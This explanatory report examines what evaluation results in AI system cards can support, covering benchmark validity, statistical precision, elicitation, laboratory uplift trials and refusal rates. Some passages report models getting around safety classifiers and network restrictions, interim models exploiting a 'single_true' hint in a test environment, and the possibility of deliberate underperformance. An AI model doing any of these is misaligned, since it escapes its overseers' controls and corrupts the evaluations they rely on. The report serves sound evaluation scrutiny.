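# What evaluation results in AI system cards can and cannot support

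## How a test result becomes a claim about risk

A system card is a document published with a new AI model in which the developer describes the tests it ran, the safeguards it added, and why it considers the model fit for release. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish one with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, is a typical example. It opens with a short summary, followed by chapters on catastrophic risks, hacking ability, harmful requests, behaviour as an autonomous agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) and the model's possible welfare. It ends with about forty pages of capability scores.

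The system card descends from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its maker, its intended uses, the uses to avoid, and its error rates for different groups of people. Commercial vision systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and people choosing such a system could not have learned this from the documentation. The paper's two sample cards described detectors for smiling faces and toxic comments.

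A smile detector does one thing, so a page of error rates comes close to describing it. Later systems needed longer documents. According to *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026), Meta published a prototype "system card" for Instagram's feed ranking in 2022 because a model card doesn't cover the whole product around a model. OpenAI then used the name for GPT-4's card, and Anthropic's card for Claude 4 tied the test results to a written policy on catastrophic risk. The documents kept growing. In *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, the blogger ypyl (2026) gives the length of that card, from February 2026, as 212 pages, and another blogger, kingjinsight, gives 232 for April's Claude Opus 4.7 card. OpenAI publishes shorter cards as web pages and edits them after release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was published on September 3 and had six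 dated changes by the end of the month, including a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test.

The label "system card" has no fixed meaning. TAIRC points out in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* that one company may use it for an application with many parts, and another for a model together with its tests and the decision to release it. Users read the cards for limits, corporate customers for assurance, journalists for something to cite, and policymakers and safety researchers for claims they can check. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz starts a review of a new model from its card, and complains that OpenAI's cards look sparse beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Anthropic (2026) posts condensed summaries on its Transparency Hub for people who will not read the full cards. Many readers will therefore see only a conclusion, such as that the alignment risk of Opus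 5 is "very low". It takes several inferences to get from any one test to a conclusion like that.

### From the task to the decision

The developer first sets the model a task and scores the attempt. It interprets the score as a sign of some ability or habit and compares that with a threshold set in its own policy. It then adds any safeguards the policy requires at that threshold, estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place), and decides whether to release the model.

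The Opus 5 card's discussion of biological and chemical weapons contains nearly all of these links. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risk, has a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy such weapons. Anthropic ran automated tests but conceded that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. Because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic applied matching protections: classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, a bug bounty, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, it judged the catastrophic risk "low but still not negligible". This argument rests mainly on a comparison with older models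 and a policy of caution, not on any single score.

This report takes its name for such a path, the "evidence-to-claim relation", from Saman Samadi, who used it in the February 2026 essay on system cards and centred a second essay on it in March, *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*. In the second essay, Samadi (2026) argues that a safety report is only as good as a reader's ability to retrace the links in the path: the object tested, the comparison, the threshold rule, the state of the safeguards, the strength of the attack and the remaining uncertainty. Samadi grants that developers must summarise and cannot publish their whole internal record. But once readers can't see the links, a test begins to serve as assurance and no longer as evidence. Visible links can still be weak. In Samadi's example, a defence looks strong only because nobody adapted the attack to it.

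Three sorts of step make up the path, and each calls for a different sort of reason.

An interpretive step is an inference from a test result to something the test did not observe. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. This kind of step needs empirical evidence that such results tend to go with the ability in question outside the test.

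A procedural step applies a rule. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. To justify that step, one only has to cite the rule and show that it covers the case. This doesn't show that the rule is wise or set at the right level.

In an institutional step, a person or body with the power to decide adopts a claim and acts on it. For example, OpenAI chose to give Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first, as its *Path to Astra* had set out before the launch. Such a decision requires authority and a judgement that the benefits are worth the remaining risk, which no test can provide. Developers sometimes pass over this judgement quickly. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote, "Informed by the testing described here, we have deployed Claude Opus 4.5". The institutional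 step can also depart from the procedural one. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release although its policy did not require it to.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) separates the same steps in a hiring example. An employer's software predicts that an applicant will leave within a year. The employer takes this as a lack of diligence and rejects the application. Even if the prediction is accurate, nobody has measured the applicant's diligence or shown that someone who might leave early should not get the job.

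### Toulmin's scheme, and one invented result

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin developed a way to expose such gaps. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in *Introduction*, present it as a series of answers to a challenger. Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?" The speaker answers with data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger then asks, "How do you get there?" The speaker answers with a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from the data to the claim. Here the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. If the challenger doubts the rule, the speaker must provide backing for it, such as the nationality statutes. The rule has exceptions, which Toulmin called rebuttals, such as alien parents or a later naturalisation in America. Because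 of these exceptions, the claim includes a qualifier, and the speaker says that Harry is *presumably* a British subject.

Two points in the scheme matter for system cards. The first is that different warrants need different kinds of backing. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Toulmin's comparison of the rule about Bermudans, which rests on law, with the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim, which rests on population statistics. A procedural step is like the rule based on law, and an interpretive step is like the rule based on statistics, so a developer who answers a doubt about what a score means by quoting its policy has offered the wrong kind of backing. The second point is that a qualifier such as "presumably" reflects specific rebuttals and does more than soften the claim, as ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)* stresses. When a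 developer writes that a model is "unlikely" to help an attacker, a reader may fairly ask which circumstances would make it likely.

One can also accept someone's evidence and still dispute the warrant, as *GroundWork* (2026) illustrates with a city's quarrel over bike lanes. Careful readers of system cards are usually in this position. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, can state the warrant openly in a side-claim, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows for AI. System cards tend to leave the warrant unstated.

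Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. The model answers 70 correctly, and the developer concludes in the system card that the model is acceptably safe to release. The datum is 70 out of 100. The warrant would have to be that a model that answers 70 of these questions correctly can be considered acceptably safe to release, which nobody would accept. The same score could serve equally well as the datum for the opposite claim, that the model knows too much to be released. The developer needs all of the following to get from the score to the conclusion.

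1. The scoring is right: the answer key has no errors, and the model did not meet the questions in its training.
2. The number is steady enough to use. If the questions are a random draw from a large pool, 70 out of 100 fits a true rate anywhere from about 60 to 78 per cent.
3. The questions represent the knowledge that matters for causing harm (the problem of construct validity).
4. Written answers stand in for practical help, so that a person who had them would get as much further at the bench as the score suggests, and no further.
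5. The score is near the model's best. Refusals did not count as wrong answers, the model did not underperform on purpose, and more time or better tools would not have lifted it much.
6. Some comparison makes 70 a low score, such as the results of specialists, or of novices with a search engine.
7. A rule, fixed before the test, says what follows from a score on this side of the line.
8. The version tested is the version released, with the same tools attached.
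9. Whatever safeguards the conclusion relies on will hold against people who try to defeat them.
10. Use after release resembles the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some failures of AI agents may show up only in real use.
11. The developer has dealt with the other dangers. Laboratory questions have no bearing on hacking, fraud or the model's own misconduct, and "acceptably safe" covers them all.
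12. Someone has estimated how many people would try to do harm with the model, how often they would succeed, and how bad the result would be.
13. Someone entitled to decide has settled how much risk is tolerable, and judged that the benefits justify it.

The seventh line contains a procedural rule, and the last contains an institutional judgement. The other lines are interpretive, and evidence could in principle count for or against each of them.

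A score of 70 could support a much smaller claim with far less additional evidence. Suppose specialists average 90 on the same questions, the developer tested a version trained without refusals, and the scoring and choice of questions are sound. The developer could then write that the model presumably falls short of a specialist's written knowledge of this work, unless tools or better prompting would close the gap. The score supports that claim, with its qualifier ("presumably") and rebuttal ("unless"), but the claim does little to settle whether to release the model.

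### Five kinds of claim

The invented conclusion went wrong by jumping from the first of five kinds of claim to the last.

A performance claim reports what happened on a test, and it can be misread without knowing how the test cases were chosen. OpenAI built the main safety benchmark in the Astra card from difficult conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A five per cent failure rate on such a benchmark would not mean that five per cent of ordinary conversations go wrong.

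A capability claim is about what a model can do when someone tries to get its best performance, which an ordinary test may not show. For example, Anthropic tested whether a model could run an influence operation, a campaign of manipulation, by itself. The finished Opus 5 refused the tasks, but this did not show whether it could have done them. Anthropic therefore also tested a helpful-only version, one without the safeguards, and found it well below the level needed for an autonomous operation.

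A capability score cannot establish how often a model will do something it is able to do. A claim about propensity needs observations of the model in situations where it has a choice, and enough of them to represent the conditions of use. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Opus 5, it caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. That figure describes use inside Anthropic, so applying it to public use requires the further assumption that the model behaves similarly there.

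A safeguard claim is about how well refusals, classifiers, monitoring or access limits prevent harm, and the evidence for it has to come from people or programs trying to get past them. What that evidence supports depends on which layer they attacked. The jailbreak tests in the Astra card use prompts designed to break down a model's refusals. OpenAI ran them on the model without its production safeguards, and states that the section measures only one layer of its defences. Good results on these tests support a claim about the model's trained resistance but are no evidence that the classifiers around it work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims (2026)* gives the example of a claim that a training method produces refusals on 99 per cent of jailbreak variants. To check it, an outsider would need the set of jailbreaks, the principles used in training,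 the scoring rubric and the exact model, but developers typically hold back the jailbreaks and omit the rubric.

All of this is still not enough to support a claim about risk, because risk also depends on who would misuse the model, how often, what other means they would have, and what damage would follow. Anthropic covers much of this in a separate Risk Report on all its models, and uses each system card to explain what the new model changes. When it calls a risk "low but still not negligible" in the Opus 5 card, it refers the reader to the Risk Report for the reasons.

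### Questions to put to a result

TAIRC gives the example of a model with "82 percent accuracy". The number is incomplete without the test version, prompts, scoring method, settings, exclusions and date. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups such details under headings that include the task, the exact system, the conditions it ran under, the metric and the baseline. Five questions cover most of what a reader of a system card needs to check.

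*What did the developer test?* The answer should describe a task, rather than a subject such as "biology", in enough detail that a reader can imagine failing it.

A test result depends on which configuration was tested. Anthropic states that its Opus 5 results come from the final model with safeguards included, unless it says otherwise. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmark on Astra without "system-level safeguards". The two uses of "safeguards" may overlap less than they seem to. Anthropic is contrasting the final model with the helpful-only version, so its safeguards include at least the model's trained refusals, while OpenAI means separate layers around the model. Percentages from the two cards therefore cannot be compared directly.

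A claim about risk depends on what the result is compared with. OpenAI compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and cautions that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets have changed. "Safer than the last model" is therefore a claim about the results in one table. Readers who want to know the absolute level of safety need a human baseline or a fixed standard.

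A test result depends on the effort behind it, including the number of attempts, the tools, the time and money spent, and the people who did the work. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house. It also says that for models that do not push the frontier, it may leave out laborious studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the absence of a worrying uplift result is then little evidence that the risk is low.

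*What result would have changed the conclusion?* This is the hardest of the five questions to answer from a card, and often the most revealing. Anthropic already had the CB-1 protections in place, and it explains in the Opus 5 card that a model's exact position relative to the threshold matters less in such cases. A higher score on the CB-1 tests would not have changed the safeguards. A somewhat lower one probably wouldn't have either, because the classification relied on the model's general capability. The case for release therefore depends much more on the protections than on those scores. A different finding could have mattered for CB-2, the higher threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nonetheless concluded, based on additional evidence from outside those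 tests, that Opus 5 was the less capable of the two and had not crossed the threshold.

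## Benchmark scores as evidence of capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. System cards contain dozens of benchmark scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that these scores are inferences about the model. Readers easily take them for direct measurements. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability has some theory of what it means to be capable at the task, but developers rarely write theirs down. Readers can partly reconstruct it from which tasks the developers set, how they score them, which version of the model they test, how they combine the answers, and what they compare the result with.

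### Five choices behind one percentage

The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI suspects that a lack of laboratory skill, especially this kind of knowledge, is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. It worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33 per cent.

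The 60 questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, and their answers should be obscure to anyone who has neither tried the work nor met people who have. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 15 right. Choosing the right option shows that a model can recognise a good answer, but not that it can produce one or notice when a beginner is asking the wrong question.

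The scoring rule matters more here than usual because Astra refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. If those count as wrong, the score is 63 per cent. OpenAI also reports a refusal-adjusted score that counts them as right, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90 per cent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran its own biology tests on Astra, leaves out refused questions, and its rule would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. Counting refusals as successes gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's knowledge, but a model that refused everything would then score 100 per cent. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

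A single chapter of a system card can report scores from different versions of a model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took several biology scores from an earlier snapshot that did not refuse requests and others from the finished model.

Averaging the answers relies on classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and the errors cancel out over many questions. Averaging counts every question equally, whereas item response theory gives each question its own difficulty and weight, so two models with 38 right answers can differ in estimated ability if they missed different questions. Jo and Wilson point out that language models break an assumption of both theories, that errors are random. The models' errors shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context. Since a benchmark normally contains only one wording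 of each question, rewording all 60 could raise or lower the overall score.

OpenAI compares the result with the 80 per cent scored by a panel of experts, taking the most common expert answer to each question as the panel's answer. Astra scores 63 or 90 per cent depending on how one treats 16 refusals, so that choice determines whether it beats the panel.

### How precise a 60-question test is

Suppose the questions are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it would get right across the whole pool is approximately

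*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For Astra's unadjusted score, *p* is 0.633 and *n* is 60. The fraction under the root is 0.633 × 0.367 / 60, or 0.0039, and its square root is 0.062. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.12, so the interval runs from about 51 to 76 per cent. The "95 per cent" means that over many such tests, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share.

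Two models scoring near this level would have to differ by about 17 points for the same formula to rule out luck, though comparing them question by question can reduce the difference needed. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many, in this case 240.

For the refusal-adjusted score of 90 per cent, the formula gives an interval of 82 to 98 per cent, entirely above the expert mark, but the formula works badly for scores near 0 or 100. The Wilson interval, a corrected version that OpenAI uses elsewhere in the card, runs from just under 80 to 95 per cent, so the pass is marginal even with every refusal counted in the model's favour.

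A confidence interval of this kind accounts only for chance in the selection of questions. A bad answer key, an unlucky choice of wording or an unsuitable set of questions can distort the score more, without widening the interval.

### Construct validity

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as what social scientists call a construct, something that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is good evidence for claims about the construct. The two core checks are that different tests of the same ability should agree to some extent (convergent validity) and that they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on a test of laboratory know-how correlate as strongly with general trivia scores as with scores on other laboratory tests,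 they probably reflect general ability.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, out of 46,114 papers searched from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78 per cent defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

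Bean and colleagues give an example of how a poor sample of tasks can mislead. The American mathematics exam AIME does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore does not predict how it will do with larger numbers, where language models struggle. They also acknowledge that two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately, and that their review left out benchmarks that companies build without formal peer review, which include many of the safety tests in system cards.

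Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can go wrong in more places. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline-booking tasks. Such a benchmark can have a consistent scoring rule and still reward the wrong thing.

A set of benchmarks can also miss a subject entirely. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The model assigned none to evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. Caban describes this as zero coverage of the capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI "across the entire public benchmark corpus", but the questions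 came from only six question-and-answer benchmarks. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, supplied 115,700 of them, and a test of social bias another 58,492. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks of coding and mathematics, and they acknowledge that companies also run specialised tests outside their sample.

The language model sorted the questions fairly reliably, agreeing with experts well beyond chance on the 597 questions they had labelled. The finding therefore supports the claim that high scores on six popular benchmarks are no evidence about loss of control. It does not rule out that developers test for loss of control in other ways. The Astra card, for example, has a long section on whether the model it describes can evade monitoring.

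### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's questions or close relatives of them. Bean and colleagues say this is likely to happen even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower form, in which developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark come to favour methods that suit it. When other researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on them. OpenAI suspects that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, is due to contamination.

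A high score on a contaminated test may show only that the model remembers the answers, but a low score is still informative because the model failed even with that advantage. The usual precaution is to keep questions private, as with the 60 laboratory questions, which have never appeared in public. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview card has a separate section on contamination, covering benchmarks for coding, chart-reading and questions with images.

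A test saturates when the best models do so well that it can no longer separate them. A genuine score on a saturated test still shows that the model can do those tasks, but not how much harder a task it could manage. Developers therefore can't use a saturated test to rule out a higher level of capability, which is often what they want to do.

OpenAI believes that its 60-question test could be saturated and is considering retiring it. This is understandable at a score of 54, since some of the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have faulty answers. The company also thinks that TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 open-ended questions about failed experiments, may soon be saturated, even though Astra's refusal-adjusted score was 63 per cent. The card does not explain why, but the remaining questions may be defective, or scores may have stopped rising.

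### Why a low score gives only a lower bound

A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded on another attempt or with different instructions or tools. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance, and any test tries only a few of the possible ways to do this. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound, since further prompting or training, longer runs, or different scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and memory) could improve them.

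A benchmark score is a lower bound on a model's capability only for the tasks in the test, and only if nothing has inflated the score. Test contamination or a generous scoring rule can make the score overstate the model's ability on new problems.

Testing a helpful-only version of a model avoids most refusals but does not always produce a higher score. On OpenAI's test of predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function, the finished version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the finished version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology, and suspects that some of the weaknesses its expert testers noticed are worse in that version than in the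 finished model. A helpful-only score is therefore also a lower bound on capability. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is discussed in the section on behaviour tests.

### The budget for the RNA-design task

There is a dispute over how much effort a fair test of Claude Mythos 5.1 requires. Anthropic used a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from an unidentified experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people at the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

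Anthropic ran the model eight times and set two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant's score. The model's average score exceeded the 75th percentile on both prediction and design, and the 90th percentile on prediction. One of the eight attempts beat the best participant at prediction. Whether the model is "as good as the best expert" therefore depends partly on whether one uses its average or its best attempt.

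Outside reviewers of the card objected that the model's budget may have been too small to show what it could do. They estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, valuing a million tokens at $50 and an expert's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. Those prices give a larger ratio, because two hours at $150 to three hours at $250 cost $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times $50. The processor adds to the model's cost, but two hours of it would have to cost $100 to bring even the lowest ratio down to 2. The $50 is probably the price of output alone, since *Behold Mythos!* lists Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, at $50 per million tokens written and $10 per million read. If the model used part of its allowance for reading, its cost was lower and the ratio higher.

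So the corrected arithmetic strengthens the reviewers' objection if the budgets should be compared in money. The two budgets were close in hours, which seems fair enough for a comparison with job candidates. But Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns what a well-resourced team could do with the model, and such a team would probably spend more than $50.

A second version of the task gives some evidence on whether a larger budget would have helped. Anthropic allowed 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports of earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but because the time, tokens and reports all changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the budget. The reviewers asked for scores at a range of budgets, which would show the effect of the budget.

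The dispute only slightly weakens the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, and the reviewers agreed with that conclusion. Anthropic treats the RNA task as an early indicator, on which good performance is necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, and the model had already done well on it. The conclusion rests mainly on the judgement of experts who found the model short of original ideas and poor at strategic judgement. If Anthropic had relied on a low RNA score to rule the capability out, an inadequate budget would have been a serious flaw.

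### Two biology tests that went wrong from the inside

A larger budget cannot fix a test if the way it was built distorts the result. OpenAI describes two examples in the Astra card, from tests it was retiring that were meant to measure whether a model could help experts design new biological threats.

One test presented five candidate proteins and asked which of them would bind to a given target. Exactly one did in every case, and OpenAI withheld this number from the model. Some interim versions of the model inferred it from a variable in the test environment whose name included the phrase "single_true". If credit requires naming exactly the right set of proteins, a random guess among all possible sets is right about 3 per cent of the time, while a random guess by someone who knows that only one protein binds is right 20 per cent of the time. The hint alone could therefore take a model with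 no knowledge of biochemistry two-thirds of the way to OpenAI's warning threshold of 30 per cent.

Astra and a helpful-only model both scored 0.0 per cent, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. A model that always named one protein at random would have scored much higher. Astra may have kept naming several proteins, or none, but the card does not explain the zero, and the score is hard to interpret as a measure of how much the model knows about proteins.

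The other test asked for DNA sequences that bind strongly to transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off. Predictive models, chiefly one called BPNet, scored the sequences, and OpenAI counted how often Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free design program. Nobody made the sequences and measured whether they bound. Astra won 11.27 per cent of 550 comparisons, far below the 90 per cent mark. A better result would show only that BPNet scored the designs highly. As models like Astra improve, it becomes harder to tell whether they are getting better at biology or copying BPNet's mistakes. The low result is also doubtful, because a sequence that would bind well can count as a loss if BPNet scores it too low.

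For a similar reason, Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. The test's automatic grader may pass designs that would not yield a working virus and reject some that would.

Laboratory results avoid this problem. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets were viable, compared with 10 to 15 per cent typically in the field. This figure comes from a company's showcase of its own product, and designing a binder is a different task from picking one out of five. Still, it is a reason not to infer from a near-zero score on one protein test that leading models are weak at protein work in general.

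### From written answers to help in the laboratory

Even a sound test of written knowledge does not show whether a model helps people carry out practical tasks. By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on written tests of virology and laboratory protocols. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners access to such models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

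One study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the latest Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT models, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had no protocols, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. They had to measure liquids accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Together these tasks approximate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

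The main outcome, fixed in advance, was success at all three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

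The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence of no effect.

Other outcomes suggested a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis devised after the results were in pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

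How beginners use a model may explain part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results. Novices are often less able than experts to ask a precise question or spot a wrong answer, and the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

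So for beginners using the models of mid-2025, expert-level written answers did not imply a large increase in practical success. This result cannot be assumed to hold for later models. The strongest model in the trial may have been GPT-5, which became available only two weeks before the end, and Hong and colleagues also expect people to get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because someone with more skill or better software around the model could get more out of it. But the trial could also overstate what most real novices would achieve, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials, which would be a serious obstacle outside the trial. OpenAI, which released Astra a year after the trial ended, treats the model's biological capability as High as a precaution and says that further laboratory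 studies may change that judgement.

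## Refusal rates and attack success rates

A refusal rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model turns down. An attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden result, or the share of targets for which at least one of a stated number of attacks does. Developers cite both rates to support claims about their safeguards, but both depend heavily on who wrote the requests or attacks and on which layers of protection the developer had switched on.

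### What goes into a refusal rate

To measure a refusal rate, a developer needs a set of prompts, a policy defining which ones the model should refuse, and a grader, usually another language model, to judge the responses. The developer also needs harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Anthropic tests its coding agent, Claude Code, ten times on each of 49 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 harmless or merely sensitive ones, such as requests to analyse data from a security test. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card reports that the model refused 79 per cent of the malicious prompts and helped with 89 per cent of the others. The older Sonnet 4.5 refused only 63 per cent of the malicious prompts but helped with 97 per cent of the others. The refusal rates alone would not show that the newer model had become less useful,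 especially to people looking for weaknesses in software. Repeating each prompt shows how consistently a model responds to it, but the sample still contains only 49 malicious prompts, so its margin of error is closer to that of a 49-question test than a 490-question one.

Sometimes the number of cases behind a percentage is unclear. Another test in the same card covers harmful tasks on a computer with a screen and mouse. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 refused all but one of 224 attempts, a rate of 99.38 per cent. But one failure in 224 would give 99.55 per cent, while 99.38 fits one failure in about 160. The difference hardly matters for safety, but it suggests that some attempts dropped out of the count.

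Graders also apply different rules. OpenAI now mostly reports a "safe completion" rate, which counts a response as a success if neither the text nor the model's actions break the company's policy. A model can therefore pass without refusing, by giving a safe, general answer.

For biology, OpenAI scores Astra at 0.998 on severe requests, 0.970 on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) and 0.978 on benign requests (the share not wrongly refused). The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.943, 0.911 and 0.989. OpenAI fairly calls the change on benign requests a slight regression, but the share wrongly refused doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. Even a small rate of wrongful refusals can affect many people, because most biology questions are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of every million biology requests are severe and the rest benign. At Astra's rates, the model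 would handle 998 of the severe requests safely and wrongly refuse about 22,000 of the benign ones. There would be fewer wrongful refusals if OpenAI's benign test prompts are trickier than ordinary questions.

Whether a refusal is wrong can also depend on who is asking. Astra completes 2.4 per cent of OpenAI's proof-of-concept exploit tasks by default, and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. Each task is to write a working demonstration that a security flaw is real. OpenAI conceded before the launch that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

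Outside researchers disagree about how common over-refusal is, but their findings are compatible. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models and finds that almost every one answered almost every benign biology question. The wrongful refusals were mostly of questions close to a dangerous subject. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the bioinformatics company LatchBio, reports that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific queries more often than test tasks with a hidden biological danger. SecureBio's dangerous prompts are about recognisably hazardous topics, while the danger in LatchBio's tasks is hidden, so a filter that reacts to alarming subject matter would do well on SecureBio's prompts and badly on LatchBio's.

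One remedy is to match the prompts. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic) contains 47 sets of three biology prompts with the same task framing, one benign, one borderline and one dual-use. If a model refuses more of the dual-use prompts than the benign ones, the cause is more likely to be the risk than the subject or the kind of task. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse, to check that a model with a low refusal rate is distinguishing between prompts and not just being permissive.

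### Prompts designed to defeat earlier models

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not describe the test prompts in the announcement, but they are presumably the cyber portion of a fixed set described in the Astra card. Attacker models wrote that set to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI therefore expects those models to refuse less often.

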